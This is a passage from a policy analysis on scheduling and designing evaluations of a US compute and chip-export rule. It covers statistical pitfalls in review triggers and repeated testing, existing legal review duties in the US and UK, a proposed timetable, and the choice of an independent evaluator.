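The first two events call for different corrections. When training becomes more efficient, dangerous work falls below the threshold, so the government may need to lower it. When chips become faster, more ordinary customers reach the threshold, and the government may want to raise it or exempt some of those customers. If both happen together, the threshold alone may no longer separate dangerous users from ordinary ones.

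An early review should examine only what has changed because of the event that triggered it. For example, a breakthrough in training efficiency is a good reason to revise a threshold in month 8, but there would still be too few months of data to judge whether the rule reduces misuse.

Attack counts are poor triggers for a review. If there are 25 independent incidents a month on average, about 7 percent of months will have 33 or more by chance alone, which is about 30 percent above the average. A trigger set at 33 would have an 83 percent chance of going off at least once in two years, even if the underlying rate of attacks stayed the same.

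### Testing the same data too often

A similar problem arises when evaluators test the accumulating data repeatedly. Suppose a rule has no effect, and they compare regulated providers with a comparison group every quarter until month 30. Each of the ten tests has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent, which is almost four times the intended rate, though lower than for ten separate experiments because the tests share much of their data. An official who wanted to defend the rule, or a critic who wanted to end it, could publish only the quarter that supported their view.

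The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted error among them. Evaluators might allow 1 percent for the first estimate and 4 percent for the final decision, which keeps the overall risk of error at or below 5 percent. Medical trials use similar methods to decide whether to stop early.

This makes the first test harder to pass. At the 1 percent level, *z* has to reach about 2.58, so a rule that really cuts independent incidents from 25 a month to 20 has only an even chance of passing after a year. With two years of data on each side, its chance of passing the final test is almost 95 percent, so failing the first test is no reason to end the rule.

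### Review duties in existing law

Several legal duties already require governments to look again at their rules. None of them fits the schedule above.

| Duty | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulatory Flexibility Act, section 610 | Ten years after the final rule, with extensions of up to five years | The rule stays in force, though small organisations that it harms can sue |
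| US Paperwork Reduction Act | Approval to collect information lasts at most three years | The government generally can't penalise people who don't supply the information |
| UK post-implementation review | Five years, then at least every five years | The regulation stays in force |
| Sunset clause | A date in the rule or statute | The rule lapses unless the government renews it |

Section 610 covers only rules with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses, governments or other organisations. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* requires agencies to consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints they have received and how far technology has changed. It doesn't require them to estimate what the rule achieved.

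Agencies have largely neglected these reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) expected agencies to conduct few more of them without tracking, oversight and meaningful enforcement. In 2021, *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, blamed the continued neglect on vague definitions, narrow coverage and a lack of consequences. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, which examined four agencies' analyses, concluded that better policies and training could improve compliance with the Act more generally.

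The three-year limit on information collections has more force because an agency that misses it may be unable to enforce its reporting requirement. But renewal is mainly about paperwork. Agencies estimate the burden, explain how they use the information and invite comments. US banks' cash reports go through these renewals and still include the little-used details that GAO identified.

British ministers have to include a review clause in most regulations that affect business, or explain why they haven't. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that departments had reviewed only two of 83 regulatory decisions made in 2011, according to Civil Service World's *Departments urged to consider social impact of drive to cut red tape*. Those decisions came before the present law of 2015, but in 2021 the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's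 regulatory analyses, found that departments completed only 40 percent of reviews on time (RPC, 2025).

Publicity has helped, up to a point. The committee began to publish lists of each department's overdue reviews and to write to the officials in charge. The number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 in December, but it was still 47 in May 2026, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The energy department had missed two deadlines it had set itself. The science and technology department, a likely candidate to administer any British compute rule, had four overdue reviews, two of which were waiting on related work.

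The backlog may soon grow. The official list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), shows more than 20 further reviews due within six months, though its data are not definitive.

A sunset clause is the strongest of these duties because doing nothing ends the rule. It works only if the agency can't simply move the date. The Bureau of Industry and Security has moved two such dates in its own chip and export rules this year:

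- Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), a notice published in April, postponed a deadline in its rules for chip factories from 13 April to 31 December 2026.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule on affiliates of companies under export restrictions until November 2026. The Bureau has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*.

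There may have been good reasons for both changes, and neither date was a true sunset clause. But the changes show that a date in a regulation doesn't by itself force a decision.

Expiry dates also influence behaviour. A provider may put off buying identity-checking software for a rule that could lapse in a year, and a customer may delay a project until the rule lapses. A good rule could also end just because its evaluators were late. A sensible design would let the rule lapse at month 30 unless the government has published the evaluation and its reasons for renewal, with one six-month extension if the evaluation is unfinished.

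### Dates for the November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department watches for countries that tolerate evasion. This could produce useful evidence of displacement, but its purpose is enforcement. The chip rule's summary mentions no evaluation, review date or expiry date.

Existing law is unlikely to set a review timetable. The Regulatory Flexibility Act covers only rules for which an agency has published a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the Bureau issued this rule without one, so the Act's ten-year review probably doesn't apply. That review could apply to the 2024 proposal on customer identification if the Bureau ever finalizes it. The three-year limit should cover the reports that exporters file to use the exemption for US companies, but not the licence requirement itself.

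The schedule would look like this for the remote-access part of the rule:

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close | Set by the Bureau |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies need a licence to continue | Set by the Bureau |
| May 2027 | Compliance check | Proposed |
| February 2028 | First estimate of effect | Proposed |
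| February 2029 | Displacement review | Proposed |
| August 2029 | Decision to keep, change or end the rule | Proposed |

Month 0 is 17 February 2027 instead of 19 November 2026, because existing suppliers can continue without a licence during the first 90 days. Counting those 90 days in the first year would make the rule look weaker than it is. The baseline should still end before customers began to react.

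Other policies may change during the same 90 days. The new deadline for chip factories falls on 31 December and the pause in the affiliate rule is due to end on 10 January. If the Bureau lets both dates stand, evaluators may be unable to tell which change caused a fall in rentals in early 2027. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that now need a licence for advanced chips. Evaluators should review the comparison group early whenever a country is added, because the policy may now cover a country in that group.

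For this rule, evaluators need a year to see which contracts end, which licences the Bureau grants and where customers go next. They will measure computing power rented, not attacks, and only a few dozen data centres may be involved, so the formulas for independent incidents would give false precision.

The proposed decision date also falls about seven months after the January 2029 presidential inauguration. A new administration would receive the displacement review soon after taking office and have time to act on it. If the decision were due in late 2028, an outgoing administration might leave it to its successor.

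The comment period is the easiest opportunity to ask for all this. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry. Researchers could also ask the Bureau to publish review dates, name an evaluator and require operators to keep their rental records from 2024 onwards. As with the 2021 notice, operators can submit figures confidentially.

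### Who should review the rule and what they should publish

The agencies responsible for a rule have a stake in its success, so they should supply data and correct factual errors but shouldn't choose the review's methods or approve its findings. For the chip rule, these agencies include the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which wrote it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

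GAO would be a reasonable lead evaluator. It reports to Congress, can examine confidential government records and has already studied how investigators use bank reports. University researchers could repeat its main calculations with anonymised data. In the British arrangement, a department writes the review and an independent committee checks it. This costs less, but it lets the department decide the timing, which is where British reviews have most often failed.

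The evaluator needs funding and access to data from the start. The American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* reports that agencies' original analyses often leave out important assumptions and methods, which makes it nearly impossible to produce a comparable analysis later. Before month 0, the government should therefore publish its definition of misuse, the baseline figures, its forecast of the rule's effects and all the assumptions behind it, the planned calculations, and the dates and error limits of the two formal tests.

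Each review should be published within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, whatever its findings. The government should respond publicly to each review and list any that are late. Customer names and decoy server locations should stay confidential.

The evaluator can also publish monthly attack counts if they appear beside the normal range. If incidents are independent and average 25 a month, about 95 percent of months will have between 15 and 35. Readers could then see that a month with 17 or 33 incidents is within normal variation and not a sign of success or failure.
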